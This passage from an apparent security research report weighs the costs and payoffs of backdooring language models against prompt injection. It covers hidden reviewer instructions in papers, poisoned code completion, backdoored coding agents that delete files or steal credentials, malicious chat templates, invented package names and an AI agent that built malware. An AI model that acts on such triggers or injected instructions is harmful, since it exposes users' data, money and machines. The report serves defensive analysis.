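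| Email injection, Chang and colleagues | Paid access to an embedding model | Sends an email | About 80% with GPT-4o |
| EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral | None, but much research | Sends an email | Worked on the real product until Microsoft fixed it |
| False blog post, OECD | None | Publishes a web page | Three AI products repeated it |

### Automated screening

Delivery is easiest when a model screens applications, research papers or advertisements, because the model reads whatever people submit. The attacker doesn't have to hope that a question will retrieve the text. The attacker also benefits directly from success, since an applicant wants the interview and an author wants the paper accepted.

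People have exploited this with plain instructions. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding text in 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that told AI tools to review the papers favourably. The authors had hidden the text from human readers, for example by printing it in white. Academic reviewers are usually supposed to form their own opinion, and the instructions could affect only those who gave the paper to a model. Finding the instructions doesn't show that they made any review more favourable.

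A backdoor would have removed the main risk for these authors, which is leaving evidence in a file with their names on it. Anyone who selects the text on the page can reveal a hidden instruction, and its purpose is plain. An ordinary phrase used as a trigger would prove nothing to a reader who didn't know about the backdoor.

However, the author would have to plant that backdoor in a model that unknown reviewers will use. Suppose that a paper has three reviewers, that each has a 2% chance of using the affected model, and that acceptance is worth $5,000 to the author (all invented figures). If a single favourable review were enough to get the paper accepted, the backdoor would be worth at most

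(1 − 0.98³) × $5,000 ≈ $294

per paper. An author with one or two papers could never recover the effort of poisoning a popular model. A middleman who sold acceptances to a thousand authors might, but would have to tell them all to use the trigger or rewrite their papers for them, and a thousand customers are unlikely to keep a secret.

An employer that runs every application through the same model is a better target than a scattered group of reviewers. An applicant who knows which model the employer uses can be certain that model will screen the application. But the applicant would still have to alter the model to plant a backdoor, and it is much easier to put an instruction to the model in a résumé. Advertisers have even less reason to plant a backdoor, because they can usually revise and resubmit a rejected advertisement until a version gets through.

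### What a backdoor adds to an instruction

These cases suggest a general argument against planting a backdoor in any system that reads outsiders' text.

1. A trigger must reach the model before the backdoor can do anything.
2. Whoever can get a trigger to the model can usually get an instruction to it.
3. An instruction needs no planting.
4. So a backdoor adds value only where instructions fail.

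The opening premise is true of any backdoor and gives neither attack an advantage. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a defence study written mostly at Google, starts from the same premise about injection, that a malicious web page can affect a model only once the system has given the model that page.

The second premise has exceptions, which is why it includes the word "usually". In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the trigger is a shopper's request, so the attacker delivers nothing and has no chance to add an instruction. That backdoor also changes what the agent searches for before it has read any text from outsiders, which an instruction on a product page could not do. The attacker likewise has no chance to add an instruction when the trigger is a date or some other circumstance. The argument therefore applies to triggers that the attacker sends or leaves in documents,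 and is much weaker for those that users supply.

As in the third premise, only a backdoor has to be planted in the model, but an injected instruction also takes work. The attacker may have to tune it for retrieval or, as with EchoLeak, get past several protections.

The conclusion becomes more precise as a formula. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker's text reaches the model, and *i* the chance that the model then obeys an instruction in it. Let *b* be the chance that the target runs a model with a working backdoor, and *a* the chance that the backdoor then responds to its trigger. If there are *n* targets, each success is worth *V*, planting costs *F*, and both kinds of text cost the same to send, then

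backdoor's profit − instruction's profit = n × q × V × (b × a − i) − F

The backdoor is the better choice only if this is positive, which requires *b* × *a* to be larger than *i*. Easier delivery raises *q* for both attacks, so when *b* × *a* is smaller than *i*, it only increases the instruction's advantage over the backdoor.

In the invented example from the start of the report, planting and survival each succeed 90% of the time and a given target deploys the model 5% of the time, so *b* is about 4%. Even if the backdoor responds to 97% of triggers, an instruction that works 4% of the time does just as well, and the attacker doesn't have to plant anything. If the attacker knows that the target runs the model, *b* rises to 81%, and an instruction would have to work 79% of the time to match the backdoor.

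#### If models stop obeying injected instructions

The comparison depends heavily on *i*, which developers are trying to reduce. If they succeed, attackers who now rely on instructions will need another method.

Newer models have not always been safer. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) tested five ways of misleading a retrieval system with a single document, on eight models and three sets of 100 questions. The most direct method, which was close to a plain instruction, worked 36% to 59% of the time on GPT-4o and 91% to 99% on the much newer GPT-5.2, but only 53% to 57% on GPT-5.5.

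*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also found big differences between models. Its attacks succeeded in 47% of scenarios against GPT-5.3, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% against Llama 4, an open-weight model. It tested each model on only 15 scenarios, so the true rate for GPT-5.3 could plausibly be from about 20% to 75%. None of these is among the newest models as of December 2026, which may resist the attacks better.

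The rates may also exaggerate the danger. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model that mentioned the false claim to reject it would count as deceived. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show that separating mentions from endorsements can change which defence looks best. The rates also measure wrong answers, and a model may resist carrying out a harmful action more strongly than giving a wrong answer.

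Taking the figures at face value, an instruction that works 55% of the time beats a backdoor that responds to 97% of triggers unless *b* is above

0.55 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 57%

Few outside attackers could be that confident about which model a target uses. But one defence, in which the model checks retrieved documents against what it learned in training, cut the direct attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 to between 7% and 9%. If the direct attack succeeds 8% of the time, the backdoor needs a *b* of only about 8%. A popular open-weight model might reach that, and whether the backdoor pays off would then depend on the cost of planting it.

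With the same defence, the attack still worked 60% to 67% of the time on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. The defence also depends on the model having learned the right answer in training, so it should help less with facts that appear only in a company's own files. For now, an attacker can probably find many targets on which instructions still work.

When injected instructions fail, an attacker who wants a wrong answer can easily plant a false statement instead. On GPT-5.5, a document that presented the false answer as a recent correction succeeded 69% to 91% of the time, well above the direct attack. The defence that protected GPT-5.2 from the direct attack also stopped most of these lies, but against a system without that protection, an attacker can get the wrong answer with a lie and doesn't need a backdoor. A false statement is less likely to be enough if the attacker wants an agent to send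 money or files. Better resistance to injection should therefore increase the value of a backdoor most in agents that can act, provided they still have permission to do something valuable. Some research combines a backdoor with prompt injection, but an attacker who did so would need the resources for both.

#### Triggers that look like ordinary text

An instruction has to specify what the model should do, and a filter can look for that, whereas a trigger can be a style or a harmless phrase. If a filter removes nearly all instructions but lets the trigger through, *i* falls towards zero while the backdoor works as before.

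There is some evidence for this advantage. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* tested a filter that looks for out-of-place words. The filter flagged about 80% of the inputs whose trigger was an odd word, but none of those written in the study's most reliable trigger style. The filter that Zhou and colleagues propose for search results checks, among other signs, how much a page reads like an instruction. A page that contains only an innocent-looking trigger would give that filter less evidence.

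A backdoor's advantage is smaller if injected instructions also get past filters. The EchoLeak email evaded a Microsoft filter built to catch them. The more convincing false passages in document-poisoning experiments read like encyclopedia entries and contain no instructions for a filter to detect.

Natural-looking text probably helps the attacker most after the attack. An investigator who finds a malicious instruction can see what the attacker wanted and search every other document for something similar, but may not connect a politely worded support ticket with the missing files, so the attacker could keep using the backdoor for longer. This would justify a higher *V* for the backdoor in the formula, particularly for someone who wants to steal from the same company over many months. The payload could still reveal the attack, because an email carrying confidential files to a stranger looks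 the same in the company's records whatever caused it.

Natural triggers also go off by accident more often. The study's best style still misfired on up to 2.5% of tickets, so an assistant that reads 2,000 tickets a day could add as many as 50 unexplained links. The attacker would then lose the secrecy that made the natural trigger attractive.

#### One backdoor in many products

Because the attacker pays for planting only once, the cost per target becomes negligible if enough targets run the model.

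The formula shows the limit of this argument, because the number of targets, *n*, multiplies the difference between *b* × *a* and *i*. If the backdoor does better than an instruction on the average target, more targets help to justify planting it. If it does worse, more targets only increase the attacker's losses relative to using an instruction. An instruction can also reach many targets, since one web page can reach every system that retrieves it.

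A backdoor has an advantage over injected instructions when the instructions must be adapted to each product. EchoLeak relied on several weaknesses specific to Copilot and would not have worked unchanged on a competitor's assistant. A backdoor in an open-weight model could spread to many companies' products along with the model. It could also last longer. Microsoft protected all its customers from EchoLeak with one fix, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Each company would have to find out about the backdoor and replace the model itself.

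But the attacker has to choose the payload before knowing what those products will do. Adding a link to a summary would work in almost any assistant but gains the attacker little. Stealing files or making a payment gains much more but depends on tools that differ from one company to the next. Many companies will also fine-tune the model on their own work, which cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate to 20% or less in experiments by Zhan and colleagues. At 20%, a backdoor would succeed less often than an instruction that works half the time, even if every target used the backdoored model.

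## Code assistants

Code assistants look like the most promising place for a criminal to use a backdoor. Some suggest lines of code as a developer types, and others write whole functions on request. Coding agents also change files and run commands themselves. Code takes effect whenever a computer runs it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. A flaw in a popular product can expose all its users, possibly for years. Developers also tend to review suggested code lightly.

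Getting the backdoor triggered is also less of a problem in code assistants. The attacker cannot alter what a developer types, so *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses triggers that developers supply in their ordinary work, such as the point where anyone writing encryption code has to choose a setting.

But a suggested flaw earns nothing by itself. After the model suggests it, several more things have to happen.

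1. The developer accepts the suggestion.
2. The flaw passes code review and testing.
3. The company releases the product with the flaw still in it.
4. The attacker finds out which product contains the flaw.
5. The attacker exploits it for gain before somebody repairs it.

The attacker can have trouble finding which products contain the flaw. The assistant runs on other people's computers and doesn't notify the attacker when a developer accepts a suggestion. If a product is open source, the attacker can search its published code. Otherwise the attacker has to test products from outside, without knowing which companies used the assistant.

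### Early attacks on code completion

Schuster and colleagues attacked two code-completion systems, one based on GPT-2, an early language model. They either added files to the public projects used for training or fine-tuned the model directly. Direct fine-tuning nearly always raised the model's confidence in an insecure option from between 0% and 20% to between 30% and 100%. They could also target a single software project. In one such attack, the chance that the model suggested an insecure encryption setting first rose from 0% to 73% inside that project, and the model almost never suggested it first elsewhere.

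Getting files into the training data did not seem difficult. Developers of code assistants usually trained them on the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, where 600 stars from users could put a project among the top 5,000 in Python.

An obvious defence is to scan the training data for insecure code. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) compared a plain attack with versions that were harder for scanners to find. Each attack poisoned 0.2% of a small model's fine-tuning data, and the model then generated ten suggestions for each relevant prompt. The plain attack produced at least one insecure suggestion for 42% of prompts and the best-hidden attack did so for 20%, so hiding the poison that thoroughly roughly halved the success rate.

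Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented another attack, CodeBreaker, in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. The scanners also missed its flaws once the model had suggested them. When the trigger was the kind of code being written, at least one of 50 suggestions was insecure for 38% to 41% of prompts, but a developer usually sees only one or a few suggestions. In a separate test with a fixed phrase as the trigger, 24% to 46% of individual suggestions were insecure.

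In August 2024, Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, asked which users an attacker should target. In their game-theoretic model, the attacker tries to maximise the average of

A × (κ − D) × T

*A* is the harm the suggested code can do, which stands for the attacker's gain. *D* is the chance that the user notices, which rises with the user's skill. κ (kappa) is the risk of exposure the attacker will accept, and *T* is how long the malicious model stays in use, which is longer when κ is small. If κ is 0.10, a beginner who notices 2% of malicious suggestions contributes 0.08 × *A* × *T*. An expert who notices half of them contributes −0.40 × *A* × *T*, so the attacker does best to give the expert good code.

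Wu and Sang therefore triggered the backdoor with signs that the user could not program. When they poisoned 20% of the fine-tuning data, the attack success rate reached 100% in most of the five models they tested. With 1% poisoned, it ranged from 0% to 58%.

They measured neither *A* nor *T*, so their model describes the attacker's choice without showing that the attack is worthwhile. It also leaves out the trade-off between avoiding detection and reaching valuable targets. People who cannot read code are the least likely to notice a flaw, but their programs probably have few users and little worth stealing. A flaw in a bank's software would have to get past people who are paid to find flaws.

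### Altered coding models

These early attacks mostly poisoned data that somebody else would train on. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) notes that such attacks are difficult in practice because outsiders typically cannot reach the training data of models that companies offer as a service. Someone who alters an open-weight model does not face this obstacle.

In July 2026, AISLE, a company that sells security products, published Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. The paper describes fine-tuning five open-weight models, from four companies in three countries, to repair security flaws. When the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models also inserted a harmless extra line as a marker. The trigger was the project itself, which the models recognised from file names and coding style.

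The marker appeared in all 613 kernel repairs that each model attempted and in none of the 328 other tasks. The models still made every requested repair correctly. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours and cost about $30 in computing. Roughly a third of the training examples contained the marker, which is easy to arrange for someone who controls the training but hard for an outsider.

The $30 covers only planting the backdoor. Mada writes that backdoored models pass review but reports no test with reviewers, and a kernel maintainer might well ask why a repair includes a line that does nothing useful. An attacker would need the model to write a working flaw that looks like part of the repair, which is probably harder to teach than a fixed marker. A Linux contributor would also have to choose the altered model over the original. AISLE has a commercial interest in raising the alarm,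 since it offers its own system to customers who want to run models on their premises, but that is no reason to doubt the measurements.

### What developers and reviewers let through

Two studies provide good evidence that developers accept insecure suggestions. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023), 30 professional developers were given three programming tasks. Those who used a poisoned chat-style assistant accepted its poisoned code in 70% to 90% of instances. They wrote vulnerable code in 70% to 100% of tasks, compared with 30% to 80% for developers whose tool only completed their lines. In the CodeBreaker study, nine of the ten participants accepted at least one of two planted flaws unchanged, and the tenth edited the code but left the flaws in. Six of the ten had security experience.

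These studies were small, and the participants were writing code for researchers, who would never release it. People may take more care with a product they have to maintain, or less if they have a deadline.

An attacker has less to gain from planting a backdoor in a code assistant when ordinary mistakes already make code insecure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that asked 44 professional developers to complete one security-related task with the popular code assistant GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write working code but did not significantly improve the code's security. Only two developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, even though the researchers had told everyone that they would check the code for it.

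In a survey reported in *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), 81.1% of respondents had seen insecure suggestions from tools that predict a developer's next edit, and 13.4% saw more than ten a day. A planted flaw would hardly stand out among so many accidental ones, but their abundance also makes planting less worthwhile, because a criminal can look for flaws that are already there. An attacker who planted a flaw has the advantage of knowing what to search for, but that advantage is smaller now that AI has made searching for unknown flaws so easy.

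Automated review is a stronger obstacle than it was. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) observes that automated reviewers increasingly determine which code changes people look at, so people may never see a flaw that gets past the software. Getting past it would have been easy in 2025. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's reviewing feature frequently missed serious, well-known types of flaw and mostly commented on style and spelling.

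Detection results were much better by October 2026. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents hide exploitable flaws in changes to 14 open-source libraries, then gave the changes to three AI reviewers. The reviewers caught 85%, 88% and 91% of 1,088 working attacks, where a catch meant repairing the code so that the attack no longer worked. Only 28 attacks (2.6%) got past all three.

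The two studies used different flaws and different tests, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly. The attackers in *CyberDual* were also capable models instructed to hide a flaw, and none had a backdoor. A small backdoored model that has learned one type of flaw may be easier to catch. Once a reviewer identifies that flaw, defenders can search other projects for it.

### A flaw that pays late

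The acceptance and review figures make a rough estimate possible. Suppose that developers accept 80% of planted flaws and that a reviewer misses 12%, in line with the experiments. The remaining chances are invented: half of the surviving flaws reach a released product, the attacker locates one in five of those, and one in five of the located flaws brings in money. The chance that a suggested flaw pays is then

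0.8 × 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00192

or about 1 in 520. A developer who accepted everything would raise this only to 1 in 417. If a second, independent reviewer also missed 12%, it would fall to about 1 in 4,300. (Real reviewers tend to miss some of the same flaws, so the fall would be smaller.)

The money also comes late, because the company may take months to release the code and the attacker then needs time to find the flaw and a way to profit from it. Meanwhile, another criminal may find the flaw first, or a routine rewrite may remove it. None of the poisoning studies tracked a flaw into a released product, so the last three probabilities in this estimate could be far too high or too low.

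### An agent that acts at once

A coding agent can skip nearly all of these steps. It runs commands on the developer's machine, often with the developer's permissions, so the payload can take effect before anyone reviews the code. Developers' machines commonly hold passwords and access keys for their employers' code and online services. Criminals can use or sell these immediately, and they already try to steal them through compromised extensions and packages.

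In November 2026, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested such a backdoor in *Kerkoporta*. Their attacker fine-tunes and publishes an open-weight model, then has no control over who uses it. The trigger is a phrase in the name or contents of a file that the agent reads while doing an ordinary task. The researchers gave two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, one of three payloads: deleting the developer's files, sending the developer's commands to the attacker, or opening the machine to remote control.

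On unfamiliar projects, the attack succeeded 33% to 63% of the time when there was one poisoned example for every four clean ones, and 84% to 95% of the time when there was one for every two. Only one configuration produced false activations. Success also depended on the program that connects the model to the developer's computer. The researchers had prepared the poisoned examples with Claude Code and then tested the same models in two other programs.

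| Model size | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 9 billion parameters | 91% | 77% | 63% |

An attacker who releases a model to the public can't choose which program people will run it in, so the lower rates matter as much as the higher ones.

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming, which would discourage people from adopting them. Further training on ordinary tasks repaired some of the damage without weakening the backdoor. The smaller model then outscored its original version on one programming test, 35.6 to 31.0, and scored slightly lower on another. Syros and colleagues argue that such gains give victims a reason to adopt the model. But the larger model still scored lower than its original version on both tests, with 47.3 against 54.3 on the harder one, mainly because it ran out of time more often.

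The backdoor also left evidence in the model's written reasoning, visible to anyone who read it when the trigger appeared. The backdoor worked on unfamiliar projects only if the model had learned to acknowledge the trigger in that reasoning. Otherwise, its success rate fell to 1% or less.

The attacker still has to get the trigger into a project that the victim's agent reads, and could usually inject an instruction there instead. Syros and colleagues did not measure how many developers would adopt a backdoored model, or what an attacker would find on their machines.

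Suppose that 1,000 developers adopt the altered model, half of their agents read a file containing the trigger, and the payload works 63% of the time. The attacker reaches 315 machines. If the credentials on each are worth $100, the attack brings in $31,500, perhaps within days. If the same developers each received ten suggestions containing a planted flaw instead, the earlier estimate gives about 19 flaws that earn the attacker money. Each would have to bring in around $1,640 to match the attack through agents, and the attacker would wait much longer. These figures are invented, and the assumption that half of the agents read the trigger makes the attack through agents look better. If only 1% do, the attacker reaches about six machines.

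### Package names that models invent

Criminals can reach the same machines without altering a model. Developers build software partly from packages, ready-made code they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Code assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names, upload malware under it and wait for somebody to follow the recommendation. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

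In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often this opportunity arises. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 each answered nearly 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented name. An earlier experiment put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models and 21.7% of those mentioned by open models did not exist. The one open-weight model in the newer test had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models.

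Smaller models that people run on their own computers may still do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a checker flagged 179 of 823 package names from local coding models as invented. Half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, so about 11% of all the names were actually missing.

The attack is cheap. Uploading a package is free, and Churilov puts the cost of a large search for invented names at about $1,160. The attacker also does not have to guess which model a victim uses, because all five models invented 104 of the same names. Together those names came up 2,699 times in 199,840 answers, an average of about 26 times each. One average name would therefore appear roughly once in

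199,840 ÷ 26 ≈ 7,700 answers

A service that handled a million similar questions a day would recommend the package about 130 times. Real questions may differ from the test questions, and some developers will notice that the package is unfamiliar. An agent that looks packages up before installing them may avoid an unregistered name, but the check is less useful once an attacker has registered that name.

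Few people seem to have taken the opportunity, despite the low cost. Within roughly six months, people had registered 25 of 2,282 names that the models had invented, or about 1%. One of the 25 contained known malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers and defenders also register such names. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

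Package registries may make the attack less profitable than its price suggests. PyPI told Churilov that, under its rules, an attacker could register only 41 of the names in an earlier version of the list. A registry can also remove a malicious package for everyone at once. Churilov did not measure how many developers would install an invented package, so the attacker's income is unknown.

Before planting a backdoor, a criminal who wants access to developers' machines has good reason to try publishing a malicious package that existing code assistants will recommend. This requires no training, and the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to adopt an altered model. The malicious code can run as soon as a developer installs the package. However, the attacker has little control over which developers follow the recommendation. A backdoor can stay inactive outside a single software project,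 as in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, but this targeting is worth the effort only if the project is valuable and its developers use the altered model.

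## What criminals and companies have done so far

Few people have registered the package names that models invent, although doing so costs almost nothing. Other attacks that involve AI products are more common. Criminals publish fake models that steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency, and companies plant hidden requests in chatbots so that the chatbots will recommend those companies. These attackers risk their own time and money, so their choice of methods is good evidence of which attacks are worth the effort. None of the attackers described below needed to train a backdoor into a model's weights.

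### Backdoors without training

An attacker who alters a chat template can get most of the benefits of a backdoor trained into the model. Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families. When the trigger appeared, the models treated the template's hidden instruction as if it came from their owner.

| What the hidden instruction asked for | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
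|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to factual questions | 15% of answers correct | About 90% correct |
| A visible link chosen by the attacker | In 90% of answers | Never |
| The attacker's task, carried out by an agent doing simulated office and banking work | 19%, 61% and 69% success on three models | 0.8% or less |

The model with the 19% rate usually reasoned only about the user's task, or reached its text limit before it finished reasoning. It did not refuse the attacker's task.

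Two demonstrations came closer to a real crime. In one, an agent bought goods from a mock online shop, and the trigger was wording that appears on ordinary checkout pages. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker, then completed the purchase as usual. In the other, a developer asked a coding agent for the finishing touches on a web application before release, and the agent added the attacker's code, which stole login credentials from anyone who opened the application. Both demonstrations were small, but ordinary use triggered both backdoors, and criminals already know how to sell card details and credentials.

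*BadTemplate* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots that sort texts into categories.

Compared with training in a backdoor, altering a model's template mainly saves the attacker the work of preparing examples and checking that the model has learned from them. The saving in computing is small, since AISLE trained backdoors into coding models for about $30 each. Altering the template also changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two percentage points on average, whereas training a backdoor into small coding agents made them worse at programming. But the attacker still has to persuade people to download a stranger's copy of a model, and a criminal who can do that with an altered template has little reason to train in a backdoor instead.

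Anyone can read a template, which puts the attacker at a disadvantage. A company can compare a template with the one the original developer published, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. Many companies alter templates for good reasons, though, so the comparison would raise many false alarms. A scanner that looked for the typical structure of a malicious template would have caught the poisoned models in the study, but a careful attacker could disguise that structure.

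Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, and its security scans flagged none of them. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Neither had committed to a fix when the study appeared.

### Altered templates on Hugging Face

Criminals were using the method by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five that were malicious. (A repository is the page and files for one model, and GGUF is a format that packs a model's weights and template into one file.) The five came from two accounts, which Düzgün treats as separate actors, and had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

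Five in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 655,000. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 repositories contain GGUF files, which makes the rate among those about one in 45,000.

One account, timdedid, published three copies of a small model that it advertised for security work. The chat template contained a trigger, a common phrase that many users would type on their first day. When the phrase appeared, the template inserted a false instruction for an agent to download and run a script. This closely imitates a backdoor, since it has a trigger and a payload, but it requires no training. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is not publicly known.

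The other account, Mir2k, attached a Windows program to each of two models. Its templates needed no trigger and made the model begin every answer with a command that would start the program if the user ran it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program is a remote access trojan (RAT), which lets an attacker control the computer. It also steals browser passwords, looks for two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. So the attacker had several ways to make money from each infected machine, and none depended on what the model knew or could do.

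#### Downloads and victims

The title of Düzgün's report gives more than 2,400 victims, based on 2,428 downloads, but in the text Düzgün treats that number as an upper limit on the people affected. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, points out the discrepancy and adds that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Mir2k uploaded its models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and added the command that starts the trojan only on 26 November, so anyone who downloaded a model before then got the trojan without anything to start it.

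The two Mir2k models had 1,946 downloads between them. If 1% of those downloads (an invented rate) led somebody to run the command, the attacker gained control of about 19 computers. At the old top price of $180 per thousand infected machines, access to all of them would sell for around $3.50. One cryptocurrency wallet with a large balance would be worth far more, which may be why the trojan searches for wallets.

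The attackers also had little time. According to Faisal, the download count had reached 2,807 by 28 November. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by the next day. Cornelißen found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, with 173 downloads.

All five models were advertised as uncensored, meaning that someone had removed their safety restrictions. The label is clever bait because the original developer does not normally offer an uncensored version, so the many people who want one have to trust a stranger. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 such models in July. An attacker who trained a backdoor into a model could advertise it the same way.

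#### What the scan could not find

Düzgün's scan was possible because it did not run the models. ThreatRoundup reports that the scan read 572,184 templates, and the scan also looked for extra data attached to model files. A backdoor trained into the weights would leave no trace in either place, so the scan would have missed it. The count of five models therefore covers only two known methods on one site on one day, and does not measure how many models have trained-in backdoors.

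### Counterfeit models and real money

Many malicious repositories contain no working model. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a campaign that the company Pluto Security uncovered in October 2026. From September, an attacker used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories, most of them posing as small test versions of the open-weight model Qwen2. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics processors, which are also good for mining cryptocurrency.

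Some models come with code that runs only if the user allows it. In this case, allowing it started the attacker's program before a model had loaded. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained only a script that installed mining software. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

This is the clearest case in which somebody made money. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. With more than 32,000 downloads across the campaign, that comes to

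$5,000 ÷ 32,000 ≈ $0.16 per download

Pluto Security warns that not every download led to an infection, so the income per infected server must have been higher than the income per download. The attacker may also have had other wallets or sold the remote access. Still, $5,000 is modest for a campaign of about two months, and the attacker had to keep working for it. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, and within days the attacker put up 19 more repositories. Researchers watched nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

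A backdoor trained into the weights would not have helped this attacker. The program ran as soon as the user allowed it, without a trigger, and the mining needed the server's processors rather than a model's answers.

#### An AI agent as the attacker

AI is making this kind of attack easier to try. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security company JFrog reported in November. On 24 November, an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 published what looked like a tuned version of a Llama model, but the files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine during a test and published the agent's access key and database password.

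Five hours later, the same account published another fake model, this time without weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent. That person lost some credentials and apparently gained nothing, but could easily try again.

#### Bait that needs no model

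The largest campaign's only connection to AI was its use of Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that JFrog found 3,501 app pages on Hugging Face and 1,559 linked repositories on GitHub, all advertising video game cheats. The researchers followed one lure to the end, and it led to a program that steals browser passwords and gaming accounts. The accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars to make the repositories look popular. In the latest wave, a new repository appeared roughly every 30 seconds for 11 hours.

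JFrog has no count of victims here either, but the attackers evidently thought it worthwhile to build thousands of pages for people who want to cheat at games. They used a trick that has worked for years, as the model of the work-averse attacker would predict.

Fake popularity also makes download counts a poor measure of an attack's success. In another case, a repository posing as an official OpenAI release showed 244,000 downloads. According to Claw Times, the security company HiddenLayer thought the count might be inflated and that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository were automated. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* adds that the malicious code was in files accompanying the model, not in its weights.

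### Attacks through developers' tools

Other attackers target the software around a model. In July 2025, someone hid an instruction in the Amazon Q extension, which connects a popular code editor to Amazon's coding assistant. The instruction was meant to make the assistant destroy data. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) says that users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had proposed a change to the extension's public code on 13 July and been given administrator credentials. Four days later, Amazon released a version containing the instruction.

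AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, found that the code was distributed with the extension but failed to run because of a syntax error, and changed nothing in customers' systems. The attacker took no data and seems not to have wanted money. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* reports that the instruction was meant as a warning about Amazon's poor security.

The economics would have been very attractive to a thief. A single weakness in Amazon's release process gave the attacker access to a product that a huge number of people already used and trusted. The attacker did not have to attract downloads or train anything. The assistant could already run commands, so the attacker only had to add an instruction.

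In August 2025, attackers stole access keys from developers by publishing malicious versions of Nx, a widely used set of packages for building software. The malware searched developers' computers for keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and where it found an AI coding assistant, it tried to make the assistant help with the search. It then posted what it found in public repositories under the victims' own accounts, which let other criminals use the keys too. Keys like these can be sold or used to break into a company, but it is unclear how much money the attackers made.

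Criminals continued to use AI platforms for malware in 2026. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator first used Hugging Face to distribute malware and by April was storing stolen data there in private datasets. The platform gave the operator free file hosting that looked respectable. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that the security company Acronis found 575 malicious "skills", or add-ons for AI agents, on a site called ClawHub. They came from 13 developer accounts, about 44 per account, which suggests that each skill took little work to produce.

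None of these reports gives the attackers' income, so they cannot show which method earns the most. They do show that attackers usually try to steal cryptocurrency, which is already money, or passwords and access keys, which have established markets.

### Companies that plant recommendations

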